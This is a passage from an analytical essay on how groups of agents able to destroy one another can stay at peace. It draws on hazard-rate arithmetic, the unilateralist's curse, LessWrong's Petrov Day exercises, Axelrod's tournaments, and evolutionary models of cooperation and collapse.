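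The model also has no one stopping an attack once it has begun. Sotos treats defence as lowering *N*, and he expects it to lag behind offence in biology, where a microbe can spread widely before anyone develops a countermeasure. But if defenders stopped half of all attempts, the median would double to 462 years. A very capable machine could help the defenders or help more people acquire the means of attack. Treating it as one more independent agent leaves out both effects, and either could change the median by far more than 28 days.

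### Agents that fail together

Independence matters even more when agents resemble one another, as copies of the same software do. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.1 per cent, because they behave as a single agent. If they form ten independent groups of a hundred identical agents, and each group fails together, the chance is about 1 per cent. So the *N* in the formula should count independent sources of failure, which may be far fewer than the agents.

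This favours making all agents alike if any single failure is fatal, but making them different if the other agents can contain a failure. Suppose ruin follows only when ten or more of the thousand agents fail in the same year.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 63% | 0.1% |
| Ten failures are needed | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |

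If agents are identical, a failure that affects one affects them all, and none is left to respond. Sotos similarly argues that in civilisations of networked machines, designed software is probably less diverse than evolved organisms, so a weapon that destroys all of it could be comparatively easy to build. Diversity helps only if the other agents could contain one that failed, so a designer needs to know whether they could before choosing between uniform and varied agents.

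### When everyone means well

Some of the agents' failures may come from honest mistakes about what would be good for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group in which each member can take some step alone and wants to take it only if it benefits everyone. Each member's estimate of the step's value has a random error and is as likely to be too low as too high, but someone will act if even one estimate is much too high.

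Suppose the true value of a harmful step is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step is beneficial. The chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50 per cent for four agents, 58 per cent for five and 97 per cent for twenty. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

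The outcome here depends on the highest estimate, which tends to become more exaggerated as the group grows, even though the average of many independent estimates tends to be accurate. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the prize wins it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents can share their evidence and reasoning, though this may be impractical, and people often disagree even after long discussion. They can also ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, since their own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, an agent in a group of two should therefore act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and an agent in a group of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that agents who correct for their own fallibility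 in this way largely escape the problem, so it is not inherent in collective action.

That correction requires agents to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable their own judgement is. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proposes a less demanding remedy, in which each agent can keep its own opinion but leaves the decision to the group or to an institution such as the law. If three of the five agents had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of taking the harmful step would fall from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. But agents that can each destroy the others don't need anyone's agreement to act, so a voting rule protects them only if they obey it or if the weapons can't be used without the required votes.

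The same reasoning counts against giving every agent a veto. When any agent can block a proposal, the agent with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group rejects too many good proposals. Requiring unanimity before a strike is therefore a good safeguard, but requiring it for a safety treaty may prevent the group from adopting one.

### The Petrov Day exercises

Users of the forum LessWrong have run something close to an experiment on this. Each year they commemorate 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming missiles was false and did not pass it on. From 2019 to 2022, the organisers gave many users the power to take down the site's front page for the rest of the day. *LessWrong's Petrov Day* lists the exercises up to 2024.

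| Year | Who could act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 125 users with launch codes | Page stayed up |
| 2020 | 270 users with launch codes | Page went down |
| 2021 | 100 users on each of two forums | Both pages stayed up |
| 2022 | Users above a reputation score that fell during the day | Page went down twice |
| 2023 | No front-page button; a poll on the day's virtues | None |
| 2024 | Ten players in a war game between two sides | No launches |

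*Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020 (2020)* records that the organiser emailed personal codes to more than twice as many users as in 2019. An impostor then sent several users an official-looking message telling them to enter their codes to keep the site up. One did, and the page went down. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since a user who believed the message would have thought that entering the code protected the site. It also shows that one deception can mislead many agents at once, which the independence assumption rules out.

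The 2022 failure began with a programming error. According to *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022*, the organisers thought that 290 users had access when the page went down after almost three hours. The error had let anyone with a score of exactly zero act, and one such user took the page down. The organisers restored it, and it went down again when the score threshold had fallen to 200 and 1,504 users had access. Anyone who calculates a lifetime from the number of authorised agents should allow for this kind of mistake.

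Across the first three exercises, organisers issued 595 sets of codes and one holder used them, a rate of about one in 600. One organiser hoped the community could someday give a thousand people the chance without anyone taking it. At one in 600, the page would survive such a test about 19 per cent of the time. This rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event, and the organisers had chosen people they trusted.

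The stakes were also tiny, and in most years there was little reason to act. Under *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019 (2019)*, one reader objected that pressing the button had no public benefit to weigh against the harm, so the exercise tested for trolls more than for honest misjudgement. Another worried that success would create a false sense of security about very different buttons. Both objections seem right. The exercises are more useful as examples of how access controls, deception and the number of people involved interact than as evidence of how people would treat a real weapon.

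### What a clean record can tell us

After the page survived in 2019, the organiser lowered his estimate from 40 per cent to 20 for the chance that it would go down, although he had more than doubled the number of holders. The 2021 record was even weaker evidence. *Petrov Day Retrospective (2021)* reports that only 30 of the 100 LessWrong users who received codes opened the email, so most of those who appeared to show restraint on that site may not have read it.

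Longer records have a similar weakness. An arrangement would last eighty years, about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, 92 per cent of the time at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year and 45 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start, the record raises the probability of the lower one to 67 per cent. That is only some evidence for choosing between rates that imply median lifetimes of about 690 and 69 years. By the usual statistical standard, eighty years without failure rule out only rates above about 3.7 per cent. Even if Sotos's figure of 180,000 dangerous biologists had been right in 2021, the chance of surviving to the end of 2026 would have been around 40 per cent.

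Uncertainty about the rate improves the long-run odds somewhat. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.7 per cent, the chance of lasting 500 years is 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the rate is known to be 0.9 per cent, the average of the two. Nearly all of that 30 per cent comes from the possibility that the rate is 0.1 per cent. An agent deciding how much to spend on safety today still faces the average rate of 0.9 per cent.

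Ruin that leaves no survivors raises a harder problem, because nobody remains to record it. Anyone who looks back will find no such catastrophe, whether the hazard rate was 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, so if we take the observer's survival as given, the absence of catastrophe is not evidence for either rate. Whether we should take survival as given is disputable, since a prisoner who survives a firing squad seems entitled to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. But the problem is serious enough that nobody should rely on the absence of shared ruin alone.

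We can learn more from near misses, because they leave witnesses, but only if someone looks for them. In the 2024 exercise, two players stood in for Petrov and reported each hour whether missiles were coming. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024), by Ben Pace, one of the organisers, records no launches and no false alarms. But during an outage, one of the two players asked a moderator by message to report an attack if the reading passed a certain threshold, which gave about a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm. Pace and a colleague, unaware of the message, decided not to count that hour because the site had been down. Pace learned only later how close the exercise had come to a false alarm.

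## Check whether future dealings make restraint pay

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both agents strike. If they will meet again, an agent that strikes now may suffer for it later, which can make restraint the better choice. Whether it does depends on how much the agent cares about later rounds and whether its victim can still respond. Suppose for now that an agent always survives being struck and can strike back in the next round.

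### How repetition supports peace

The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. The political scientist Robert Axelrod says it is below 1 because people care less about later payoffs and because the relationship may end before the next round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30.

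Let *R* be the payoff from peace, *T* the payoff from striking a partner that holds back, and *P* the payoff in each round of punishment. Suppose each agent holds back until the other strikes, and then strikes in every later round. An agent that keeps the peace gets *R* in every round. An agent that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* ever after. Keeping the peace is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

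Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, *T* was 4, *R* was 3 and *P* was 1, so δ must be at least one third. The threat of permanent punishment is believable in this model because an agent that expects its partner to strike in every round does best by striking too.

The argument fails if both agents know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished later for striking in that round, so both will strike. Since that will happen whatever they do earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent that knows when its rival will lose the ability to retaliate faces much the same problem, even if the two will keep meeting after that date.

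A more general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If agents are patient enough, repeated dealings can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each agent more, on average, than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. Peace is one of many such patterns, and permanent conflict also remains an equilibrium.

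Some of these patterns are very unequal. Axelrod considers a meek agent whose partner attacks it in every other round. He sets *T* at 5, *R* at 3, *P* at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0. If fighting back would mean permanent conflict, the meek agent does better by submitting whenever δ is above one half. An equal peace has the same threshold at these payoffs. Patience makes peace possible, but it does not determine whether agents reach it or on what terms.

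### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod first became interested in game theory partly because of the risk of nuclear war, as he recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992). To find out which strategies do well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, he invited game theorists to submit computer programs, and received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. In each round, each program could cooperate or "defect" (make the hostile move). The payoffs were the same as in the example of the meek agent.

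Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, while two programs that always cooperated with each other would have earned 600 each. The top eight entries were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the other entries averaged 401.

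One of those others, Joss, copied tit-for-tat but defected one time in ten when its opponent had just cooperated. When the two met, Joss defected in the sixth round, tit-for-tat retaliated in the seventh, Joss retaliated for that in the eighth, and so on. Joss's second unprovoked defection, in round 25, started another series of retaliations, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss won the game by 241 points to 236, but both scores were very low. A more forgiving program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won the tournament if someone had entered it.

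Axelrod published these results and held a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries. This time the players did not know how long each game would last. Tit-for-tat won again. It never defects first or more often than the other player, so it cannot outscore its opponent in any single game, but it won the tournament by getting others to cooperate. Axelrod credited its success to avoiding needless conflict, retaliating promptly, forgiving after retaliating and being easy to understand.

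Later work makes tit-for-tat's victory look less general. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which tries to escape from cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. Many entrants had designed their programs with tit-for-tat in mind, which made the field unusually favourable to it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries, in sixteenth place.

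Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident occurs, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, tit-for-tat still won. But when Knight and colleagues gave each move in the second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat finished outside the top ten. Axelrod suggested returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat, so that feuds would die down.

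Mistakes and tougher opponents never removed a player from the game, because Axelrod's model assumes that no player can eliminate the other or walk away. Tit-for-tat depends on that assumption because it must survive a defection before it can retaliate, and a strategy that waits for two defections must survive both. In the model, letting the other player defect first can put tit-for-tat at most five points behind, which was its margin of defeat against Joss. If Joss's first defection had destroyed its opponent, tit-for-tat would have finished with the 15 points it had earned in the first five rounds, with no seventh round in which to retaliate.

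### When a strike removes the punisher

What follows is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from Axelrod's book. Let *q* be the chance that a strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate, and let *W* be the attacker's payoff in each later round if it goes unpunished. The attacker still gets *T* at once. After that it can expect *qW* + (1 − *q*)*P* per round. Peace holds only if

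*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ(*qW* + (1 − *q*)*P*)

Suppose *R* = 3, *T* = 5, *P* = 0 and *W* = 4. An attacker that escapes punishment is then better off than it was at peace, and one that is punished gets nothing after the first round.

| Chance that the victim cannot retaliate, *q* | Attacker's expected payoff in each later round | Lowest δ that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
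| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | None |

When *q* is zero, this is the ordinary condition for permanent punishment. As *q* rises, only more patient agents keep the peace. Once *q* reaches 0.75, the attacker's later rounds are worth as much as peace on average, and no δ below 1 is high enough to keep the peace. For Wohlstetter's force with a one-in-three chance of clearing its last five hurdles, *q* would be about 0.67, and peace would require a δ of about 0.87.

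Axelrod thought the superpowers could reach arms control even without formal treaties. He argued that, as in the trenches, the preconditions would exist once the two sides knew they would be dealing with each other indefinitely. This is reasonable if both have secure second strikes, because *q* is then close to zero. Without them, either side could end the relationship by attacking, so he would be assuming what he needs to prove.

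Protection against retaliation has a similar effect to a higher *q*. A missile shield blunts retaliation, as McNamara had warned, although the United States maintained when it began deploying a new system in 2002 that such systems only reduce the damage from an incoming strike. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models two countries that fight for ever once either attacks. A shield raises the aggressor's payoff in every later round of fighting, but not its gain from the surprise attack itself. In the example above, a shield that raised *P* from 0 to 1 would raise the required δ at *q* = 0.5 from 0.67 to 0.80. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a shield makes its owner less afraid of being attacked.

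### Patience can favour war

Where *q* is high, longer horizons can make matters worse. At *q* = 0.8, an attacker gains 2 in the first round and an average of 0.2 in every round after that. An agent with δ = 0.5 values the whole gain at 2.2, and an agent with δ = 0.95 values it at 5.8. If *T* is 1 instead of 5, attacking brings a loss at first. An agent with δ below 0.91 then doesn't attack, because the immediate loss matters more to it than the later advantage, but a more patient agent does.

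Economists have found the same reversal in fuller models of conflict. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that agents who value the future more may waste more on conflict, because a victory can improve the winner's position for a long time, whereas a settlement tends to leave relative strength as it was. The waste also grows as conflict becomes more effective. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where the parties could not write complete contracts about the future. Subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

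These results are consistent with Axelrod's, because the agents in his game face the same choices and payoffs in every round, whatever has happened before, so none of them can gain a lasting advantage. A designer who wants to rely on future dealings to restrain agents therefore needs to know whether a successful attack would leave the attacker permanently better off. If it would, choosing leaders who take a long view may not help.

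### What a background hazard does

The hazard rate from the previous section also affects whether an agent keeps the peace while the arrangement lasts. Let *h* be the chance per round of ruin regardless of what this agent does, and count every payoff after ruin as 0. The agent reaches the next round with probability 1 − *h*, so its discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − *h*).

Without the hazard, an agent with δ = 0.70 when *q* is 0.5 values peace at 10 and an attack at about 9.7, so it holds back. If *h* is 10 per cent, its discount factor falls to 0.63, below the 0.67 needed for restraint. Peace is now worth about 8.1 and an attack about 8.4, so it attacks. It does so because it expects less of a future in which to enjoy peace or suffer punishment, even though its character and its rival's behaviour are unchanged.

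The effect is small when the hazard is small. This agent keeps the peace as long as *h* is below about 4.8 per cent. The nine agents in the previous section produced a hazard of 0.9 per cent a year. If a round lasts a year, that would lower a δ of 0.70 only to about 0.69, which would change the behaviour of an agent only if it was already close to the threshold. The effect could be much larger during a severe crisis, when ruin may seem quite likely within weeks.

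This calculation also assumes that the hazard is the same after an attack as before it. Some of the danger may come from the rival, for instance from its faulty warning systems, and destroying the rival would remove that part. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.8 faces a hazard of 10 per cent, again with *q* at 0.5. If the hazard would continue after a successful attack, peace is worth 10.7 and attacking 10.1. If a successful attack would end the hazard, attacking is worth 13. Helping a rival prevent accidents can therefore remove a reason for its enemies to attack it.

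### Small, frequent and reversible dealings

Axelrod recommends dividing large issues into many small steps, so that agents don't have to stake everything on a single act of trust. The gain from cheating on any one step is then small compared with the value of the steps still to come. Henry Kissinger arranged Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war in stages, each coordinated with Egyptian moves towards normal relations. Businesses likewise prefer to collect payment for a large order in phases, as they make the deliveries.

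Frequent dealings help too, because δ is the weight an agent gives the next round, and a sooner round gets more weight. If an agent values a payoff two years away at half its present worth, its δ is 0.5 when rounds are two years apart and about 0.97 when they are a month apart. Small dealings also help agents survive mistakes. An accidental violation may set off repeated rounds of retaliation, but the agents can still notice the pattern and stop it.

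But an agent that can destroy its partner can still do so however many small dealings the two have. Monthly meetings raise δ, but in the example no δ is high enough once *q* reaches 0.75. Small dealings restore Axelrod's condition only if they also make a decisive strike less likely to succeed or less worthwhile.

Giving each agent something it would lose with its partner makes destroying that partner less worthwhile. Axelrod notes that exploiting a player who cannot retaliate may not be worthwhile if it ends the benefits that player provides. Suppose trade raises the payoff from peace from 3 to 3.5, and the extra 0.5 disappears if the partner is destroyed. Peace is then possible even at *q* = 0.8 for an agent with a δ of at least 0.83. But the trade has to be hard to replace. An attacker that could seize the partner's factories and run them itself would have a higher *W*, so trade might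 no longer discourage it from attacking.

Whether small steps can keep *q* low depends on how quickly each side detects cheating. Axelrod argues that an arms control agreement is stable only if the victim can detect violations before they leave its power to retaliate too weak to deter cheating. He began his project believing that one should be slow to anger, but the tournaments persuaded him to favour a prompt but moderate response to each small violation, because letting violations accumulate may require a response so large that it causes further trouble.

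Equal cuts become riskier as arsenals shrink. Suppose two states with 100 missiles each agree to destroy ten at a time. A state that cheats on the first step has 100 missiles against 90, which is a small advantage. If both have honestly cut to 20 and one cheats on the next step, it has 20 against 10, which may be enough to disarm the other. So the later steps need better inspection than the early ones, or the states should stop while both still have forces that could survive an attack.

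Making the steps reversible also has a drawback. If the states put missiles in monitored storage instead of destroying them, the victim of cheating can recover its forces, but the cheater can recover its own just as easily and may have a head start. Reversibility protects a state only if that state can detect the cheating and rearm before the cheater is ready to strike.

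## Ask whether competition selects for restraint

The agents in the previous section chose by comparing their payoffs. Competition can also make restraint more or less common without anyone comparing payoffs, because successful agents leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Populations of bacteria change this way, and to some extent so do populations of firms, states and software. The designer of an arrangement that has to outlast its first members needs to ask what kind of agent will be common later.

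### How a strategy spreads

Biologists describe this process with the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, according to the history in tecoevo's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Suppose that a share *x* of a large population holds back, the rest strike, and agents meet at random. Let *H* be the average payoff from holding back and *S* the average payoff from striking. Then

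Rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*H* − *S*)

In the stag hunt used earlier, *H* is 3*x* and *S* is 1 + *x*, so restraint spreads if more than half the population already holds back and dies out if less than half does. The threshold was the same for an agent that calculated its best choice, although the agents here don't calculate. In the prisoner's dilemma, *S* is 1 + 3*x*, which exceeds *H* by 1 whatever *x* is, so restraint declines unless the whole population already holds back.

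An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant cannot invade once nearly everyone uses it. John Maynard Smith introduced the concept in 1972 and developed it with George Price the following year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. By the usual test, a strategy is stable if it does better against itself than any mutant does against it. If some mutant does equally well against it, the strategy must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Holding back and striking are both stable in the stag hunt, but only striking is stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

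Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, fails the second part of the test in a repeated game without mistakes. An agent that always cooperates does exactly as well as the tit-for-tat players around it, so such agents can become common by chance, and strikers can then exploit them.

A stable strategy can still be bad for the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1 + 2*x*, so it falls from 3 to 1 as strikers take over. Suppose the population grows when the average is above 1.5 and shrinks when it is below. Once fewer than a quarter of the agents hold back, the population shrinks, but the strikers' share keeps rising because they still do better than the rest. The equation contains only the difference between the two payoffs, so a loss that falls equally on everyone cancels out, however large it is, much as the shared catastrophe did in Tan's AGI race.

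### Evolving to extinction

Evolutionary suicide happens when a population adapts in a way that undermines its own survival. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that many ecological models produce it but that few researchers have looked for it in living populations.

*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that secrete enzymes to break organic matter down into dissolved food, which any nearby cell can absorb. A mutant that makes less enzyme has as much food around it as its neighbours do and more energy left for growth. In a single isolated site, making less is therefore an advantage at any level of production, so enzyme production falls generation by generation until there is too little food to keep any of the microbes alive.

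Damage to others can spread for the same reason. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model*, a plant and a fungus can each take up a resource that its partner needs but that doesn't help it grow. This weakens the partner, which then takes less of what the first organism needs. Organisms that do more damage have an immediate advantage over those that do less, and both populations quickly evolve to extinction.

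In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) produced such a collapse in laboratory cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They fed it gelatin, which the cells can use only after secreting an enzyme to digest it. A mutant strain that makes no enzyme hardly grows alone, but in mixed cultures it grew about 1.4 times as fast as the cooperators, which make the enzyme. Fresh medium flowed through the vessel at a constant rate, so a population had to double about every six hours to avoid being washed out.

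Two cultures of cooperators held a steady density for eight days. Four others started with 10 per cent cheaters, which are enzyme-deficient cells. The cheaters' share rose to about 80 per cent in three of these, and density fell steadily in all four. Density ended below the detection limit in three cultures and at about a sixth of the cooperators' level in the fourth, where the cheaters' share had declined.

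The researchers added the cheaters, so the experiment alone does not show that a healthy population would produce cheaters that destroy it. But by the end, 3 per cent of the cells in one cooperative culture and 5 per cent in the other had also stopped making the enzyme. Eight days may have been too short for those cultures to collapse.

A population can drive itself extinct without selection being the cause. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found that a soil bacterium grown on glucose made its surroundings so acidic that no living cells remained after 24 hours. Moderate doses of an antibiotic saved the population by slowing its growth. The researchers suspect that cells that consumed glucose quickly had outcompeted those that used it more sparingly, but did not test this.

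### Why one worldwide population is different

Cooperation survives in nature partly because populations are divided into groups. In a simple example, two groups of 100 start with 90 and 10 cooperators. The first grows to 200, of whom 176 cooperate, and the second to 110, of whom 9 cooperate. The cooperators' share falls within each group, from 90 to 88 per cent and from 10 to about 8 per cent, but rises from 50 to about 60 per cent overall because the more cooperative group grew much more.

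This is group selection, and it works only if differences between groups outweigh the advantage cheaters have within each group. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on why some single-celled parasites kill themselves, explains that group selection works only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys what the group gains by cooperating. Groups have to stay fairly separate, and successful groups have to replace failed ones faster than cheaters spread.

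A single worldwide population meets neither condition. With only one group, nothing offsets the decline inside it, and if it dies out, no neighbours arrive to fill the space. The soil microbes in an isolated site are in this position, as are agents that can all perish together. Selection could lead such agents to avoid total ruin only if some of them suffered it and others did not, but total ruin by definition affects them all.

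Smaller disasters leave survivors, but the survivors' habits may be the wrong ones. If states that strike first tend to win limited wars, and other states copy the winners, striking first becomes more common with each war, even though it could be fatal to everyone once each state can destroy the rest. So a long history of competition is poor evidence that the agents it produced will be careful with a new kind of weapon.

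### Destroyers who bring cooperation back

In some models, danger instead raises the level of cooperation. *The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) studies a game in which groups of *n* agents form at random from a population of cooperators, defectors and "jokers". Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff and adds *r* to a common pool. Defectors contribute nothing. Cooperators and defectors share the pool equally. Each joker removes *d* from the pool, takes no share and always gets a payoff of 0.

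In one of the paper's examples, *n* is 5, *r* is 3 and *d* is 0.4. Here is how a lone newcomer does in a large population of another type.

| Population | Typical payoff | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2 | Defector | 2.4 |
| Defectors | Slightly below 0 once a joker is present | Joker | 0 |
| Jokers | 0 | Cooperator | 0.4 |

Each type can invade the one before it, so the population cycles from cooperation to defection to destruction and back again. Cooperators can invade jokers because a lone cooperator in a group with four jokers keeps the whole pool. Its payoff is 3 − 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, after subtracting its contribution and the damage. A defector in the same group would get −1.6. Without jokers, defectors would take over and cooperators would never recover.

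The recovery requires *r* to be greater than 1 + (*n* − 1)*d*. With *n* at 5 and *r* at 3, *d* must be below 0.5. If *d* is 0.6, a lone cooperator among jokers gets −0.4, and the population ends up all jokers permanently. For the cycle to occur in a large population, *d* must in any case be below 1, so a joker destroys less than a cooperator contributes. The formula implies that much stronger destroyers would end cooperation permanently.

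*Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) tests whether the cycles depend on assuming an infinite population. Cycles appeared in every simulation, with both 100 and 1,000 agents and under three rules for how agents imitate one another. When new types arise very rarely, the population spends equal time in each of the three states under two of the rules, so even where the Joker effect works, everyone is a joker about a third of the time.

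Both papers rely on mutation, which in these models means that an agent occasionally switches type at random. Without it, a finite population eventually consists of one type and stays that way. Jokers spoil the common pool and lower other agents' payoffs, but the number of agents stays fixed, so there is always a full population in which the next cooperator can appear. If jokers destroyed the other agents, no one would be left to restart the cycle.

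Cetin and Bingol (2018), in *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation*, found a similar limit in a model where a hundred agents can remember some of their partners and refuse to play with known defectors. When even two defectors gain a little from meeting, agents lose out by refusing to play, so memory shrinks over the generations and defection takes over. When meeting a defector causes a loss, memory becomes useful and protects cooperation. A still greater threat brings defection back. This model, too, restores the population to a hundred after every generation, however badly the last one did.

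### Groups that face a shared loss

Experiments with people test more directly whether the prospect of a common disaster produces cooperation. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated part of it ten years later and describes the design. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each person began with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability that they knew in advance.

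Splitting the target equally costs each person €20 and leaves them €20. If nobody contributes, each person keeps their €40 only if the disaster does not happen.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money if nobody contributes | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | None of 10 |

Groups facing a 10 per cent risk were right to keep their money if they cared only about its expected amount, and at 50 per cent keeping it and cooperating were equally good. The 90 per cent groups matter most, because cooperation would have left each member with five times as much money on average, and half of those groups still failed.

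Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, used the replicator equation to find out when contributors can spread in a game of this kind. A group of *N* agents needs *M* contributors. Each contributor pays a fraction *c* of its endowment, and if the group falls short, its members lose everything with probability *r*. One agent's contribution changes the result only if exactly *M* − 1 of the others contribute. Contributors therefore do better than the rest when

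*r* × (probability that exactly *M* − 1 of the others contribute) > *c*

With groups of six, a target of three contributors and a cost of 10 per cent, this gives the following results.

| Risk of loss, *r* | Contributors die out if their share starts below | Otherwise their share settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | Any level | – |

A higher risk makes cooperation easier to start and more common once it has started. Contributors always die out if the risk is below about 29 per cent. In small populations, chance can raise the share of contributors to the level cooperation needs to spread. Santos and Pacheco found that a population of fifty then spends most of its time in a cooperative state if the risk is high.

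Large groups do worse because each agent's contribution is less likely to decide whether the group succeeds. If half the members must contribute, the chance of being decisive is at most about 35 per cent in a group of six and 12 per cent in a group of 48. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements may achieve more than a world summit. That advice suits problems that agents can solve in pieces. It is less useful if one defector anywhere can ruin everyone, because a local agreement then protects its members only if every other locality has one too.

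Their model also assumes that agents who lose their endowments when their group fails return to the population and copy more successful agents. When the group is the whole world and the loss is final, the formula still describes what a single agent stands to gain by contributing, but agents cannot correct their mistakes by copying others after failure.

People cooperate better to avoid a disaster when they know exactly where the danger begins. In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), a known threshold made it virtually certain that groups would act to avoid disaster, even when they were unsure how bad it would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Players who know the threshold can see that a missing contribution will cause the failure, but when it is uncertain, each contribution changes the odds only slightly, so players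 are again tempted to leave it to others.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found better results when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. This communication had no effect on committed free riders, though, and an arrangement that needs nearly everyone's cooperation can tolerate few of them.

### When the payoffs change too

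So far the payoffs have stayed fixed while the strategies competed. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets both evolve. In its repeated game, an agent that cooperates bears a cost *C* and gives its partner a benefit *B*. Mutations can change an agent's strategy or its payoffs, but a larger benefit always comes with a larger cost. In the main example, *B* = 1.25*C* + 1.75, with *C* starting at 1 and *B* at 3.

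Most agents cooperate at first, so a mutation that increases *B* − *C* spreads. But *C* rises by a larger proportion than *B*, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's formulas, show how many of the strategies that cooperate with themselves, and how many of those that defect against themselves, can resist invasion.

| Cost, *C* | Benefit, *B* | Gain from mutual cooperation | Cooperative strategies that resist invasion | Defecting strategies that resist invasion |
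|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 26% | 27% |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 19% | 31% |

As the possible gain from cooperation doubles, the advantage shifts from cooperation to defection. In the simulations, defectors came to dominate, and the average payoff often fell while the payoff available to cooperators was still rising. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation through the threat of permanent punishment also rises. It equals *C*/*B* here, and goes from 0.33 to 0.69.

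The result depends on how costs and benefits are linked. When mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost, cooperation remained stable. When costs rose faster than benefits and each mutation affected only the payoffs of the agent carrying it, cooperation became more common even though it was worth less. Stewart and Plotkin also let exploited agents recover part of their losses, which changed the game from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, and agents took turns giving way.

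Anyone designing an arrangement should recheck the payoffs as the relationship develops. Two states that open their networks to each other may both grow richer, but each also gives the other more to seize or disable. If the gains from attacking grow faster than the gains from peace, cooperation can undermine a peace that was stable at the start.

### Weapons and early human equality

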